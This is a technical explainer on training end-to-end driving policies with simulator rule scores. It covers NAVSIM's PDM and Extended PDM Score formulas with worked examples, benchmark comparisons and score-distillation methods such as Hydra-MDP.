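# Training driving policies on rule scores from simulators, and the limits of those scores as safety preferences

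## Why driving policies are trained on simulator scores

A driving policy is a neural network that turns a car's sensor readings into a plan for where the car goes next. The input usually consists of camera images, the car's own speed and acceleration, a navigation command such as "left" or "straight", and, in some systems, laser scans (lidar). The output is a planned trajectory, a short list of positions and headings for the car, usually over the next four seconds. A controller then calculates the steering and acceleration needed to follow it.

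Most of these driving policies learn by copying human drivers. Since 2024, researchers have also trained them on rule scores. A simulator plays out a planned trajectory, checks the outcome against fixed rules (no collision, stay on the road, keep a safe gap, make progress) and returns a number. Researchers first used these scores to test finished policies. In training, the score can be a value for the network to predict, a basis for preferring one trajectory to another, or a reward.

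### What copying human drivers leaves out

Learning by copying, or imitation learning, needs only recordings. A test car logs its sensor readings and the path its human driver took, and training adjusts the network until its plans resemble the human ones. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(y_i,\, \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

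Here $o_i$ is a recorded observation, $y_i$ is the trajectory the human drove from there, and $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ is the trajectory the policy plans with its current parameters $\theta$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows with the difference between the two trajectories and is commonly the mean squared distance between matching points. The method is stable and scales with the amount of recorded driving. Its only source of supervision is the human log, as *DriveZero* (2026) points out, so the log's quality and coverage limit what the policy can learn.

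A loss of this kind measures how closely a plan resembles the human's, which is a poor guide to danger. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, give the example of overtaking, where a plan that strays only slightly from the human path can leave the lane or hit the other car, yet the loss is still small. As an invented example, suppose the human passes a slower car with half a metre to spare. One plan runs 0.6 metres closer to that car and crashes. Another follows the human line but stays three metres further back, which is harmless. The harmless plan has a squared error of 9, which is 25 times the crashing plan's 0.36.

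Another example is emergency braking, where the car ahead stops suddenly and the human driver stops behind it. A plan that ends three metres short of the human's stopping point is safe, while a plan that ends three metres past it may be a rear-end collision. Squared error is symmetric, so it penalizes both plans equally. *Beyond Planning* (2026) describes a related problem in braking situations, where the possible futures fall into two groups: the car either stops or proceeds. Training with a symmetric loss produces the median between them, so the brake commands come late.

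Closeness to the human path is also a weak safety signal in measurements. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, let one policy drive through simulated scenes and compared its plans with the human route. The plans lay a median of 1.2 metres from the human path in drives that ended in a collision, and 2.0 metres in drives that the policy completed. The two groups of drives differ in more than their outcome, so the figures do not show that staying close causes crashes, but looking for large deviations would not have identified the drives that crashed. Across 83 planners, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, found almost no correlation between average distance from the human trajectory and a planner's score when it had to keep driving in simulation. *Beyond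 Waypoint Regression* (2026) compares ways of teaching a policy about collision risk, and the variant with the smallest distance error also has the highest collision rate, though the difference is small in absolute terms (0.12% against 0.07% for the variant chosen in the paper).

Shang and colleagues tested how much their own policy lost by training on imitation alone. They used the PDM Score, the rule score of the NAVSIM benchmark, here on a scale of 0 to 100. The policy scored 82.5 when trained only on human trajectories and 88.8 when trained on both human trajectories and rule scores. With rule scores added, it stayed on the drivable area more often (97.3, up from 91.2) and made more progress, but its collision subscore hardly changed (97.9, up from 97.6). Part of the overall gain is built in, because the policy was trained on the same score used to test it. When trained on rule scores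 alone, the policy scored 87.2, with a worse collision subscore (95.3) than with imitation alone. The results are therefore a reason not to rely on imitation alone, but Shang and colleagues still use it as half of their training signal.

### What a simulator adds

For each scene, a recording contains only the trajectory the human drove, so it has no evidence of what would have happened if the driver had gone a metre further to the left. A simulator can supply that evidence by starting from the recorded positions of everything in the scene, moving a model car along the candidate plan, and checking at each step whether the car overlaps another road user or leaves the road. In the overtaking example, the two cars overlap, so the score drops to zero however closely the plan follows the human one.

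Scoring trajectories in a simulator provides much more supervision than human driving alone. NAVSIM's training set has about 103,000 scenes with one human trajectory each. Shang and colleagues score 8,192 candidate trajectories per scene, for a total of more than 840 million, almost none of which were driven by a human.

Some faults of imitation can be fixed without a simulator. For the braking problem, a simpler fix is an asymmetric loss, which penalizes errors more in the dangerous direction. *Beyond Planning* uses one. This kind of adjustment can't fix the overtaking problem, because whether a half-metre deviation from the human path matters depends on where the other car is, which the distance to that path doesn't measure.

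Driving research uses three main kinds of simulator, which differ in where their scenes come from. Log-based simulators start from recorded traffic. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) introduced one that uses nine-second snippets of real driving. The simulator places every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian using the first second, then either replays their recorded motion or generates it with a model of driver behaviour. It works with positions, outlines and road maps, and produces no camera images.

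Developers build the scenes in game-engine simulators by hand. *CARLA* (2017) presents a widely used open simulator of urban driving, with digital assets made for the purpose. Such a simulator can render the view from any position and stage any event. However, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *AETHER*'s comparison of simulators, its images differ visibly from real ones and hand-made scenery is expensive to extend.

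Reconstructed-scene simulators rebuild a real recorded scene in three dimensions, often with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many soft coloured blobs that a computer can render from new viewpoints. In AlpaSim, a simulator of this type that *OpenLongTail* (2026) describes, the reconstruction supplies the camera images, while a ground mesh and a map are used to check for collisions and lane keeping. Image quality falls as the car moves away from the recorded path. Li and colleagues also list generative simulators, in which a network generates images that look realistic but can be inconsistent from one moment to the next.

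### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

In an open-loop test, the policy plans once from a recorded moment, and the evaluator scores that plan. In a closed-loop test, the car carries out the start of its plan, the simulator produces the view from the new position, and the policy plans again. A small error changes the policy's next input, so it can grow.

In *NAVSIM*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) test policies open-loop by giving each policy one real set of sensor readings and holding its plan fixed for four seconds. They don't need to generate new camera images, so they can test on large amounts of real data. They found that the PDM Score tracks closed-loop results much better than distance-based scores do, but warn that a high PDM Score does not guarantee good closed-loop driving.

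Later evidence supports both statements. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results for eight methods on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, and finds a rank correlation of 0.90. The sample is small, though, and some methods clearly change order between the two benchmarks. Used alone, NAVSIM's collision subscore predicted closed-loop success much less well (0.45) than its progress subscore (0.83).

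Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested leading policies on a more basic skill, turning at a junction. On NAVSIM's turns, the plans of four of these policies succeeded 86 to 95% of the time under a strict rule. In three closed-loop simulators, the same four policies succeeded on only 9 to 68% of turns, even under a looser rule. An open-loop score can evidently rank policies roughly correctly and still overstate what any of them can do.

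Part of the reason is where the trajectories start. Gao and colleagues measured how often one policy's plans inside a junction left a one-metre corridor around the human path. The plans left it on 2 to 3% of frames when they started from the human driver's recorded positions, and on 12% when they started from positions the policy had reached by itself. Computing a rule score only at recorded moments adds new trajectories to the training data, but they all start where a human driver had put the car.

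### What "high-fidelity" means

Fidelity, as Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, define it, is the accuracy with which a model represents selected properties of the real thing. The word "selected" matters, because a simulator can be accurate in one respect and crude in another. Four respects bear on rule scores:

- scene geometry, meaning where the road edges, lanes and obstacles are;
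- vehicle motion, meaning how the car responds to steering and braking;
- the behaviour of other road users;
- sensor images.

Shang and colleagues call NAVSIM a "high-fidelity" simulator. It simulates a simplified overhead view of the scene, in which vehicles are rectangles on a map. The car moves according to a kinematic bicycle model, a standard approximation that treats it as a two-wheeler and ignores tyre forces. The traffic is non-reactive, so other road users repeat their recorded motion whatever the simulated car does. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) use "low-fidelity" for simulators that replace sensor simulation with known positions and approximate vehicle motion kinematically, and NAVSIM does both.

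The description "high-fidelity" is still partly accurate. NAVSIM takes its geometry from real maps and labelled recordings, which contain some labelling errors, and its camera images are real photographs because the policy receives only what the test car recorded. It simplifies vehicle motion and the behaviour of other road users. In the 2025 version, Cao and colleagues let other vehicles react to the car and added rendered views from positions near the human driver's path, but pedestrians still follow their recorded movements.

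These simplifications can change how a drive is scored. In closed-loop tests, Li and colleagues found that replayed traffic inflated the number of collisions but led to an undercount of those the tested car caused. A replayed driver does not brake for a car that has stopped early, so a policy trained on the outcome would learn from a crash that a real driver might have avoided.

### Preferences without a human judge

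The term "preference" comes from the training of language models, where it often refers to a person's choice between two answers. In this line of driving research, a safety preference is a ranking of trajectories by their simulated outcomes. The simulator plays out two plans for the same scene, and the training procedure marks one as preferred and the other as rejected, largely based on their rule scores. Shang and colleagues also consider resemblance to the human driver's trajectory when choosing the pair, but no one judges which of the two plans is safer.

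Other projects ask people to judge driving. For the dataset described in *WOD-E2E* (2025), trained raters scored three candidate trajectories per scene from 0 to 10, with safe and feasible plans scoring at least 6. Human judgments and rule scores can differ widely. For *DriveJudge* (2026), Sun, Xie and colleagues had annotators label short stretches of human driving as reasonable or unreasonable, then checked whether NAVSIM's 2025 score separated the two. The score ranked a reasonable stretch above an unreasonable one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The test was harder than usual because the researchers had deliberately collected driving that the rules scored badly.

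Shang and colleagues acknowledge three limits on preferences made this way. First, the preferences depend on the design of the rules, and the PDM Score, a fixed weighted formula, cannot capture every risk in complex traffic. Second, they depend on the simulator's precision, because any error in the simulated outcome carries over to the preference. Third, high-fidelity simulators are scarce, which restricts the amount and variety of training data. Shang and colleagues suggest extracting preferences from recorded driving instead, without the exact labels of every object and lane that a simulator needs.

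## How a planned trajectory gets its rule score

NAVSIM turns a planned trajectory into a number in four operations. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, write them as one nested function:

$$S(u) = G\big(h(m(T(u)))\big)$$

Here $u$ is the trajectory the policy requests. Execution, $T$, turns it into the motion of a simulated car. Measurement, $m$, extracts physical quantities from that motion, such as acceleration or overlap with another vehicle. The subscore mapping, $h$, converts each quantity into a subscore between 0 and 1, usually by comparing it with a threshold. Aggregation, $G$, combines the subscores.

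In a hypothetical example, a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) along a city street. A van parked half on the kerb blocks part of the lane ahead, and the policy plans a path around it.

### From eight waypoints to 41 simulated states

NAVSIM takes its scenes from OpenScene, a compact release of 120 hours of driving from the larger nuPlan dataset. OpenScene stores two frames per second, each with sensor readings and a labelled box around every nearby road user and object, together with a detailed map. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, by Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, explains that the map is used for simulation and scoring, and that the policy under test cannot access it. But the policy's navigation command is derived from the map. NAVSIM finds the point 20 metres ahead on the centre line of the route and issues "left" or "right" if that point lies more than 2 metres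 to one side. Obstacles don't affect the command, so in the example it is "straight", and the policy has to find the van in the camera images.

The policy outputs eight waypoints, half a second apart, and NAVSIM holds this plan fixed for four seconds. *FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software interpolates the waypoints into a continuous trajectory and how a tracking controller then drives a simulated car along it, updating ten times per second. The controller is a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method that chooses steering and acceleration by minimizing a weighted sum of squared tracking errors and squared control effort. It leaves a small deviation from the plan uncorrected if correcting it would take harsh steering.

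The kinematic bicycle model then moves the car. In its usual textbook form, it is

$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot{\theta} = \frac{v}{L}\tan\delta$$

where $(x, y)$ is the position of the rear axle, $\theta$ the heading, $v$ the speed, $\delta$ the steering angle and $L$ the distance between the axles. The equations rule out sliding sideways or turning on the spot, whatever the plan requests.

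The simulation runs for 40 steps of 0.1 seconds, giving 41 states including the starting state. NAVSIM computes every subscore from these states, not from the waypoints, so a policy's score depends on the trajectory the controller produces, which can differ from the plan. Other road users follow their recorded motion, with their boxes interpolated from two positions per second to ten. The procedure has no random element, so the same plan in the same scene always receives the same score.

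### The five subscores

**No at-fault collision (NC).** Replayed traffic cannot avoid the car, so NAVSIM counts only collisions that it classifies as the car's fault. The car is at fault if it hits something stationary, if its front strikes anything, or if it has a side collision while in an intersection or across more than one lane. It is not at fault if another vehicle runs into the back of it. An at-fault collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian sets the subscore to 0, and one with a static object, such as a traffic cone, sets it to 0.5. The parked van is stationary but belongs to the vehicle class, so hitting it gives 0.

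The **drivable-area compliance (DAC)** subscore is 0 if any corner of the car's bounding box ever goes outside the map's lanes, intersections and parking areas, and 1 otherwise.

**Ego progress (EP).** "Ego" is the field's word for the car under test. This subscore compares the distance the car covers along its route with the distance that a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, covers in the same scene. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, introduced PDM-Closed, which works from exact positions and the map instead of camera images. It builds on the Intelligent Driver Model, an older formula for following traffic that sets a car's acceleration to

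$$a\left(1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $a$ is the maximum acceleration, $v_0$ the target speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $s^*$ the desired gap, while $\delta$ is now a fixed exponent. The car accelerates until it nears its target speed or the gap shrinks to the desired size. PDM-Closed runs this formula with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, and three lateral positions (the centre line and one metre to either side). It simulates these 15 candidates with the same kind of controller and car model, scores them and picks the one with the highest score.

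From the description in *FlowR2A*, the progress subscore can be written as

$$\text{EP} = \min\left(1,\; \frac{p}{\max(g\,p,\; g_{\text{ref}}\,p_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

where $p$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the distances that the policy and PDM-Closed cover along the centre line, and $g$ and $g_{\text{ref}}$ are the products of their NC and DAC subscores. If PDM-Closed gets 40 metres down the street without a violation and the policy gets 36 metres, EP is 0.9. A policy that covers 44 metres cleanly scores 1, with no bonus for the extra distance. Multiplying by $g$ prevents a plan that speeds off the road from raising the standard. When the achievable distance is below about 5 metres, as in a traffic jam, EP defaults to 1.

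**Time to collision (TTC).** At each simulated step, NAVSIM projects the car forward at its current speed and heading, in increments of 0.3 seconds, and checks for a collision. The subscore is 1 if the time to collision always stays above 0.9 seconds, and 0 otherwise. At 10 metres per second, the car covers 9 metres in that time, so it scores 0 if it is still heading straight for the van when the gap falls to 8 metres, even if it then swerves and misses.

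For the **comfort (C)** subscore, NAVSIM checks six quantities: forward and sideways acceleration, total and forward jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and the speed and acceleration of turning. Each has a fixed limit that nuPlan's developers derived from human driving. If a plan exceeds any limit at any moment, its subscore is 0. In the policies and scenes that Zhu and colleagues evaluated, plans failed this check in only 0.14% of cases, so in practice the subscore adds nearly the same amount to every plan.

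### From subscores to the PDM Score

The PDM Score multiplies the two gates by a weighted average of the other three subscores:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

For the street with the van, four different plans would score as follows.

| Plan | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the van with room to spare, covering 36 of 40 metres | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 11.5/12 = 0.958 |
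| Covers all 40 metres but swerves late | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7/12 = 0.583 |
| Misses the van but hits a traffic cone | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 × 7/12 = 0.292 |
| Hits the van | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The plan that hits the cone also fails the time-to-collision check, because the projected car normally reaches the cone shortly before the real one does.

Among comfortable plans that pass both gates, the weights prevent a plan that fails the time-to-collision check from outscoring one that passes it. A plan that passes the check scores $(7 + 5\,\text{EP})/12$, which is at least 0.583, while a plan that fails it scores at most 0.583, even with full progress. A car that starts at rest on an open road and never moves makes no progress but passes everything else, so it ties at 0.583 with the late swerve at full progress. Training a policy on the total alone would not favor either plan.

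### What human drivers score

On NAVSIM's standard test set, called navtest, human drivers average 94.8 on the 0-to-100 scale. Dauner and colleagues list the components as 100 for NC, DAC and TTC, 99.9 for comfort and 87.5 for progress. With both gates at 100, the formula gives

$$\frac{5 \times 87.5 + 5 \times 100 + 2 \times 99.9}{12} = 94.8$$

Humans lose 5.2 points, less than 0.02 of them for comfort and the rest for progress. They cover less ground than PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that can drive at the speed limit whenever its own checks allow it. The human average therefore depends on how fast this one planner drives. After the first NAVSIM competition, Dauner and colleagues corrected how PDM-Closed selects its trajectory, which changed the progress standard for everyone.

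This recalculation works only because the human gates are all at 100. NAVSIM multiplies the subscores within each scene and then averages over the 12,146 test scenes, and *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) warns that multiplying the average subscores gives a different result. For TransFuser, a policy trained by imitation, the published averages are 97.7 (NC), 92.8 (DAC), 92.8 (TTC), 100 (comfort) and 79.2 (progress). Putting these into the formula gives 80.1, while the real score is 84.0. The real score is higher because failures tend to occur together. A plan that crashes usually also fails on time to collision, but the crash already sets that scene's score to zero, so the second failure can't lower it further. Multiplying the averages deducts points for both failures.

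The perfect human subscores mostly result from how Dauner and colleagues chose the scenes. They removed every scene in which the human scored below 0.8, to filter out labelling errors such as a misplaced box that the human seems to drive through. A collision, a departure from the road or a time-to-collision failure lowers the score to 0.583 or less, so this filter removed every scene where the human had one of these failures. In the unfiltered recordings, humans average 90.9, with 99.4 for NC, 97.0 for DAC and 97.9 for TTC. Dauner and colleagues also removed scenes that were too easy, where a car that kept its speed and heading scored above 0.8. Together, the two filters cut that strategy's average on the training scenes from 78.7 to 22.4.

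Learned policies have passed the human average. FPD-Drive-Pro, the version in *FPD-Drive* (2026) trained on additional generated data, scores 95.5. Its progress subscore is 93.1, compared with 87.5 for human drivers, and it scores 99.3 on both gates and 97.4 on time to collision. An NC average of 99.3 over 12,146 scenes is equivalent to roughly 85 crashes with other road users. The model outscores human drivers because its extra progress outweighs its extra violations, which is a weak basis for calling it the safer driver.

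### The Extended PDM Score

The second version of NAVSIM, which Cao and colleagues released in 2025, uses a longer formula:

$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \text{DDC} \times \text{TLC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{LK} + 2\,\text{HC} + 2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

It has four gates instead of two, and five weighted terms instead of three. The old comfort subscore is gone.

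| New subscore | Role | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Driving-direction compliance (DDC) | Gate: 0, 0.5 or 1 | Travelling too far against the direction of traffic within a short time window |
| Traffic-light compliance (TLC) | Gate: 0 or 1 | Entering an area controlled by a red light |
| Lane keeping (LK) | Weight 2 | Staying too far from the lane's centre line for too long, except in intersections |
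| History comfort (HC) | Weight 2 | Breaking the old comfort limits, with the car's recent past included in the check |
| Extended comfort (EC) | Weight 2 | Differing too sharply in motion from the plan made for the previous frame |

NAVSIM's first version computed driving direction but gave it no weight. Its comfort check began at the start of the plan, so a plan that required a sudden change of speed at its first moment could pass. History comfort joins the plan to the previous 1.5 seconds of real driving, so the jump appears as a spike in jerk. Extended comfort needs a previous frame. When there is none, NAVSIM drops the term and divides the weighted sum of the remaining terms by 14.

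The extra terms reduce the time-to-collision check's share of the weighted average from 5/12 (0.417) to 5/16 (0.313). The late swerve past the van now scores 11/16, or 0.688, if it passes everything else. A plan that keeps a safe distance and makes three-quarters of the possible progress, but drifts within its lane and differs sharply from the previous plan, scores 10.75/16, or 0.672. The swerve therefore ranks slightly higher. Between two comfortable plans, the old formula never ranked one that failed the time-to-collision check above one that passed it. Such cases are plausible because extended comfort is hard to pass. In Cao and colleagues' March 2026 table of results, most policies average below 71 on it, even from the original recorded positions.

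Cao and colleagues also added a filter for rules that the human driver broke. NAVSIM runs the human trajectory through the same checks, and if the human fails one, it sets the policy's subscore for that check to 1. Suppose the van blocks the whole lane and the human passes it by driving briefly on the wrong side of the road. Without the filter, a policy that does the same would fail the driving-direction gate and score zero, but with the filter it loses no points for it. The filter also makes the traffic-light gate workable. Dauner and colleagues had left traffic lights out of the first version because faulty light labels made human drivers appear to run red lights. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can also hide real failures, since human driving is not always safe.

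### The two-stage protocol

A policy tested only from recorded positions never has to recover from its own mistakes. Cao and colleagues therefore added a second stage, in which the policy plans again from positions it might have reached.

Before any policy is tested, the researchers prepare a set of starting points around the position the human driver reached after four seconds. The points are 0.5 metres apart sideways, up to 2 metres on each side, and 5 metres apart along the road, over the range the car could reach by braking or accelerating at 4 m/s². Each point gets a plausible heading and recent motion from a similar human trajectory. They discard points where the car would already be breaking a gate rule and render camera images for the rest with 3D Gaussian splatting.

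In the first stage, the policy plans from the real images. NAVSIM simulates the plan and records its score, $s_1$, and the point where the car ends up, $\hat{x}$. In the second stage, the policy plans from every prepared starting point $x^i$, and each of these plans gets its own score, $s_2^i$. In both stages, other vehicles now follow the Intelligent Driver Model and react to the car. The final score is

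$$s = s_1 \sum_i \hat{w}^i s_2^i, \qquad \hat{w}^i = \frac{w^i}{\sum_j w^j}, \qquad w^i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x^i - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

with $\sigma^2 = 0.1$. The weights favour starting points close to where the policy's first plan led. Suppose the safe plan past the van scores 0.969 in the first stage, and just two starting points lie near its end, at distances of 0.2 and 0.5 metres. Their normalized weights are 0.74 and 0.26. If the policy drives perfectly from the nearer point and crashes from the other, the second stage yields 0.74 and the final score is 0.72. A starting point a full metre away would have had less than a hundredth of the nearer point's weight.

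Cao and colleagues multiply the two stage scores because the product matched closed-loop results better than the average did. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, against about 70% for the best single-stage version. This comparison left out the terms for traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort because nuPlan's closed-loop test does not support them. The two-stage test needs about 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 for an eight-second closed-loop drive.

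The official test set for this protocol, navhard, has 450 real starting points and 5,462 synthetic ones. Scores are much lower than on navtest, partly because the protocol multiplies two imperfect stage scores. PDM-Closed scores 56.6 despite its access to exact positions. It led the March 2026 table, but FPD-Drive-Pro has since reached 58.1. PDM-Closed's progress subscore is 100 because NAVSIM measures progress relative to PDM-Closed, but it does poorly on extended comfort (36.0 in the first stage and 29.7 in the second).

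Researchers also apply the EPDMS formula to navtest in a single stage, which produces much higher scores. Li and colleagues report 88.9 for FlowR2A this way. Cao and colleagues discourage the practice. An EPDMS of 88.9 on navtest cannot be compared with one of 58.1 on navhard.

### How other benchmarks score a drive

The PDM Score closely resembles the closed-loop score in nuPlan, the simulator for which Dauner and colleagues built PDM-Closed. In nuPlan, each drive lasts 15 seconds and the planner keeps replanning. The weighted terms are time to collision, progress, comfort and compliance with the speed limit. At-fault collisions, leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and failing to make progress act as penalties. A car that never moves on an open road would receive a heavy penalty, usually a score of zero, whereas the PDM Score gives it 0.583. On a scale of 0 to 100, Dauner and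 colleagues measured 93 for PDM-Closed when other vehicles replay their recorded motion and 92 when they react. Replaying the human driver's trajectory scored 94 with recorded traffic and 80 with reactive traffic. The human trajectory falls short of 100 partly because the tracking controller sometimes drifts from the recorded path. It probably scores lower with reactive traffic because it stays fixed while the other vehicles no longer behave as they did in the recording.

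Bench2Drive, which runs in the CARLA simulator, is more lenient than NAVSIM towards single mistakes. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines the driving score as the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction and averaged over 220 short routes. The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A policy that finishes its route but hits one car scores 60 out of 100, whereas one such crash in NAVSIM reduces the score to zero. The benchmark also reports a stricter success rate, which counts only routes completed in time without any infraction. Neither measure checks time to collision, so a near miss doesn't lower either one.

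HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator built from reconstructed real scenes, computes a score at every moment of the drive. With the weights given in *Latent-WAM++* (2026), the formula is

$$\text{HD-Score} = R_c \times \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{NC}_t \times \text{DAC}_t \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC}_t + 2\,\text{COM}_t}{7}$$

where $R_c$ is the share of the route completed, $T$ the number of moments scored and $\text{COM}$ the comfort subscore. There is no comparison with PDM-Closed. *HUGSIM* (2024) argues that most situations allow several acceptable driving styles, which makes one planner's progress a poor standard, and that the other measures are enough in a closed-loop test.

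The base FPD-Drive model, trained without the additional generated data, has a PDM Score of 94.9 on navtest. In preliminary results on 345 HUGSIM scenarios, it has an HD-Score of 45.1 and completed an average of 55.3% of each route. The formulas explain only part of the difference between the scores, because the model had never trained on HUGSIM's scenes and had to keep driving from wherever its own plans took it.

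## Training a network to predict the scores

To score a plan, NAVSIM needs the labelled movements of everything around the car for the next four seconds. These labels are available in a recording but not to a car on the road, which has only its sensors. In score distillation, researchers therefore run the simulator in advance on a fixed set of several thousand candidate trajectories, called an anchor vocabulary, and store every candidate's subscores for each training scene. They then train a network to predict those subscores from sensor input alone. On the road, the network predicts subscores for each candidate, and the car follows the candidate with the best combined score.

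"Distillation" means training one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). Here the teacher is the simulator with its rules. *Hydra-MDP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) won a NAVSIM competition with this method, and most later work on the method starts from its design.

### The anchor vocabulary and the heads

To build the vocabulary, Li and colleagues randomly sampled 700,000 trajectories from nuPlan and grouped them with K-means, which sorts items into a chosen number of clusters and represents each cluster by its average. Their larger vocabulary has 8,192 of these averages, called anchors, each with 40 positions and headings over four seconds. Every scene uses the same anchors, so the candidates for a straight road still include sharp left turns.

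The network converts camera images and lidar data into feature vectors that describe the scene. It also encodes each anchor as a vector and adds the car's current motion. Attention then combines the result with the scene features, weighting parts of the scene by their relevance to that anchor. Small output networks, called heads, turn each anchor's vector into scores, with one head for imitation and one for each rule.

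The imitation head outputs a probability for each anchor. Its training target favours anchors close to the human trajectory:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp(-d_i)}{\sum_j \exp(-d_j)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{im} = -\sum_i y_i \log S_i^{im}$$

Here $d_i$ is the squared distance between anchor $T_i$ and the human trajectory, and $S_i^{im}$ is the predicted probability. If one anchor's squared distance is 2 larger than another's, its target is $e^{-2}$ times the other's, or about 14% of it.

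Each rule head outputs a number $S_i^m$ between 0 and 1, a prediction of the subscore $\hat{S}_i^m$ that the simulator gave anchor $i$ on rule $m$. The loss is binary cross-entropy, summed over all rules and anchors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{kd} = -\sum_{m,i} \left[\hat{S}_i^m \log S_i^m + (1-\hat{S}_i^m)\log(1-S_i^m)\right]$$

Suppose an anchor runs into the parked van from the earlier example, so its simulated collision subscore is 0. A prediction of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the rule loss, while a prediction of 0.1 adds 0.1. Training minimizes the sum of the imitation loss and the rule loss.

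The simulator's labels can depend on things the sensors miss, such as a cyclist hidden behind a van. The network then cannot predict the right subscore in every scene. The loss is lowest when the prediction equals the average subscore over all scenes with the same sensor input. If a cyclist emerges into the car's path in one such scene out of twenty, the best prediction is 0.95. A predicted gate value is therefore best read as a probability of passing.

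### How the heads choose a plan

Li and colleagues combine the heads into a cost and pick the anchor with the lowest one:

$$\tilde{f}(T_i) = -\Big(w_1 \log S_i^{im} + w_2 \log S_i^{NC} + w_3 \log S_i^{DAC} + w_4 \log\big(5S_i^{TTC} + 2S_i^{C} + 5S_i^{EP}\big)\Big)$$

With $w_1$ at 0 and the other weights at 1, this is the same as choosing the highest predicted PDM Score, because the logarithm turns the product into a sum. But some heads fit their targets better than others, so Li and colleagues tuned the weights by trying many combinations. In the best combinations, the weights were typically 0.01 to 0.1 for imitation, 0.1 to 1 for each gate, and 1 to 10 for the weighted average.

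A weight below 1 weakens a gate's effect. A predicted collision subscore of 0.8 would normally reduce a plan's total by 20%, but a weight of 0.5 shrinks that reduction to 11%. The weights correct for prediction errors and don't measure how serious a crash is.

The table shows results on navtest for versions with 8,192 anchors.

| Version | PDMS (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 80.9 |
| Trained to predict the total PDM Score | 80.2 |
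| Trained to predict separate subscores | 83.0 |
| Separate subscores, tuned weights | 85.7 |
| Separate subscores, tuned weights, progress added as a target | 86.5 |

Predicting the total directly did worse than imitation alone. Li and colleagues attribute this to the irregular distribution of the PDM Score. Very different plans can also have the same total. For example, a plan that swerves late and one that never moves both score 0.583, so the network has to give them the same output. In *Driving on Registers*, Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with DrivoR, a policy that generates its own 64 candidate plans for each scene. DrivoR scored 90.0 on validation data when it predicted six subscores and 88.2 with only the total.

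Tuning the weights mainly helped the car stay on the road, raising drivable-area compliance from 91.7 to 96.1. Shang and colleagues object in *DriveDPO* that separate score heads like these don't directly optimize the policy.

A simpler alternative is to detect nearby objects while driving and check the anchors against them. Li and colleagues tried this with 4,096 anchors, and it raised an imitation policy's score only from 79.7 to 79.9. Predicting the subscores gave 82.6. Any detection error carries over into the checks, whereas the rule heads learn directly from the simulated outcome.

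### More rules and more flexible candidates

Adding a rule to this design takes one more set of simulated labels and one more head. In *Hydra-MDP++*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) noticed that their policy broke traffic rules, strayed from the centre line and changed its plan abruptly between frames. They added heads for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, three rules that the Extended PDM Score also includes. Their version of lane keeping requires the car to stay within 0.5 metres of a lane's centre line at every step.

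The researchers also introduced extended comfort, but did not add a head to predict it. A single anchor has no extended-comfort score, because the score also depends on the previous plan. Most of the policy's improvement on this measure came from a change in how it combined image features from the current and previous frames, which raised the subscore from 92.3 to 97.7.

With a small image network (ResNet-34), the new heads raised driving-direction compliance from 97.5 to 98.9 and lane keeping from 65.5 to 67.2, while progress fell from 80.4 to 79.2. The overall extended score rose from 79.5 to 80.6. These totals aren't comparable with official EPDMS results, because Li and colleagues gave lane keeping and extended comfort a weight of 5 each, whereas NAVSIM uses 2. A larger image network made a bigger difference than the new rules, raising the original PDM Score from 86.6 to 91.0.

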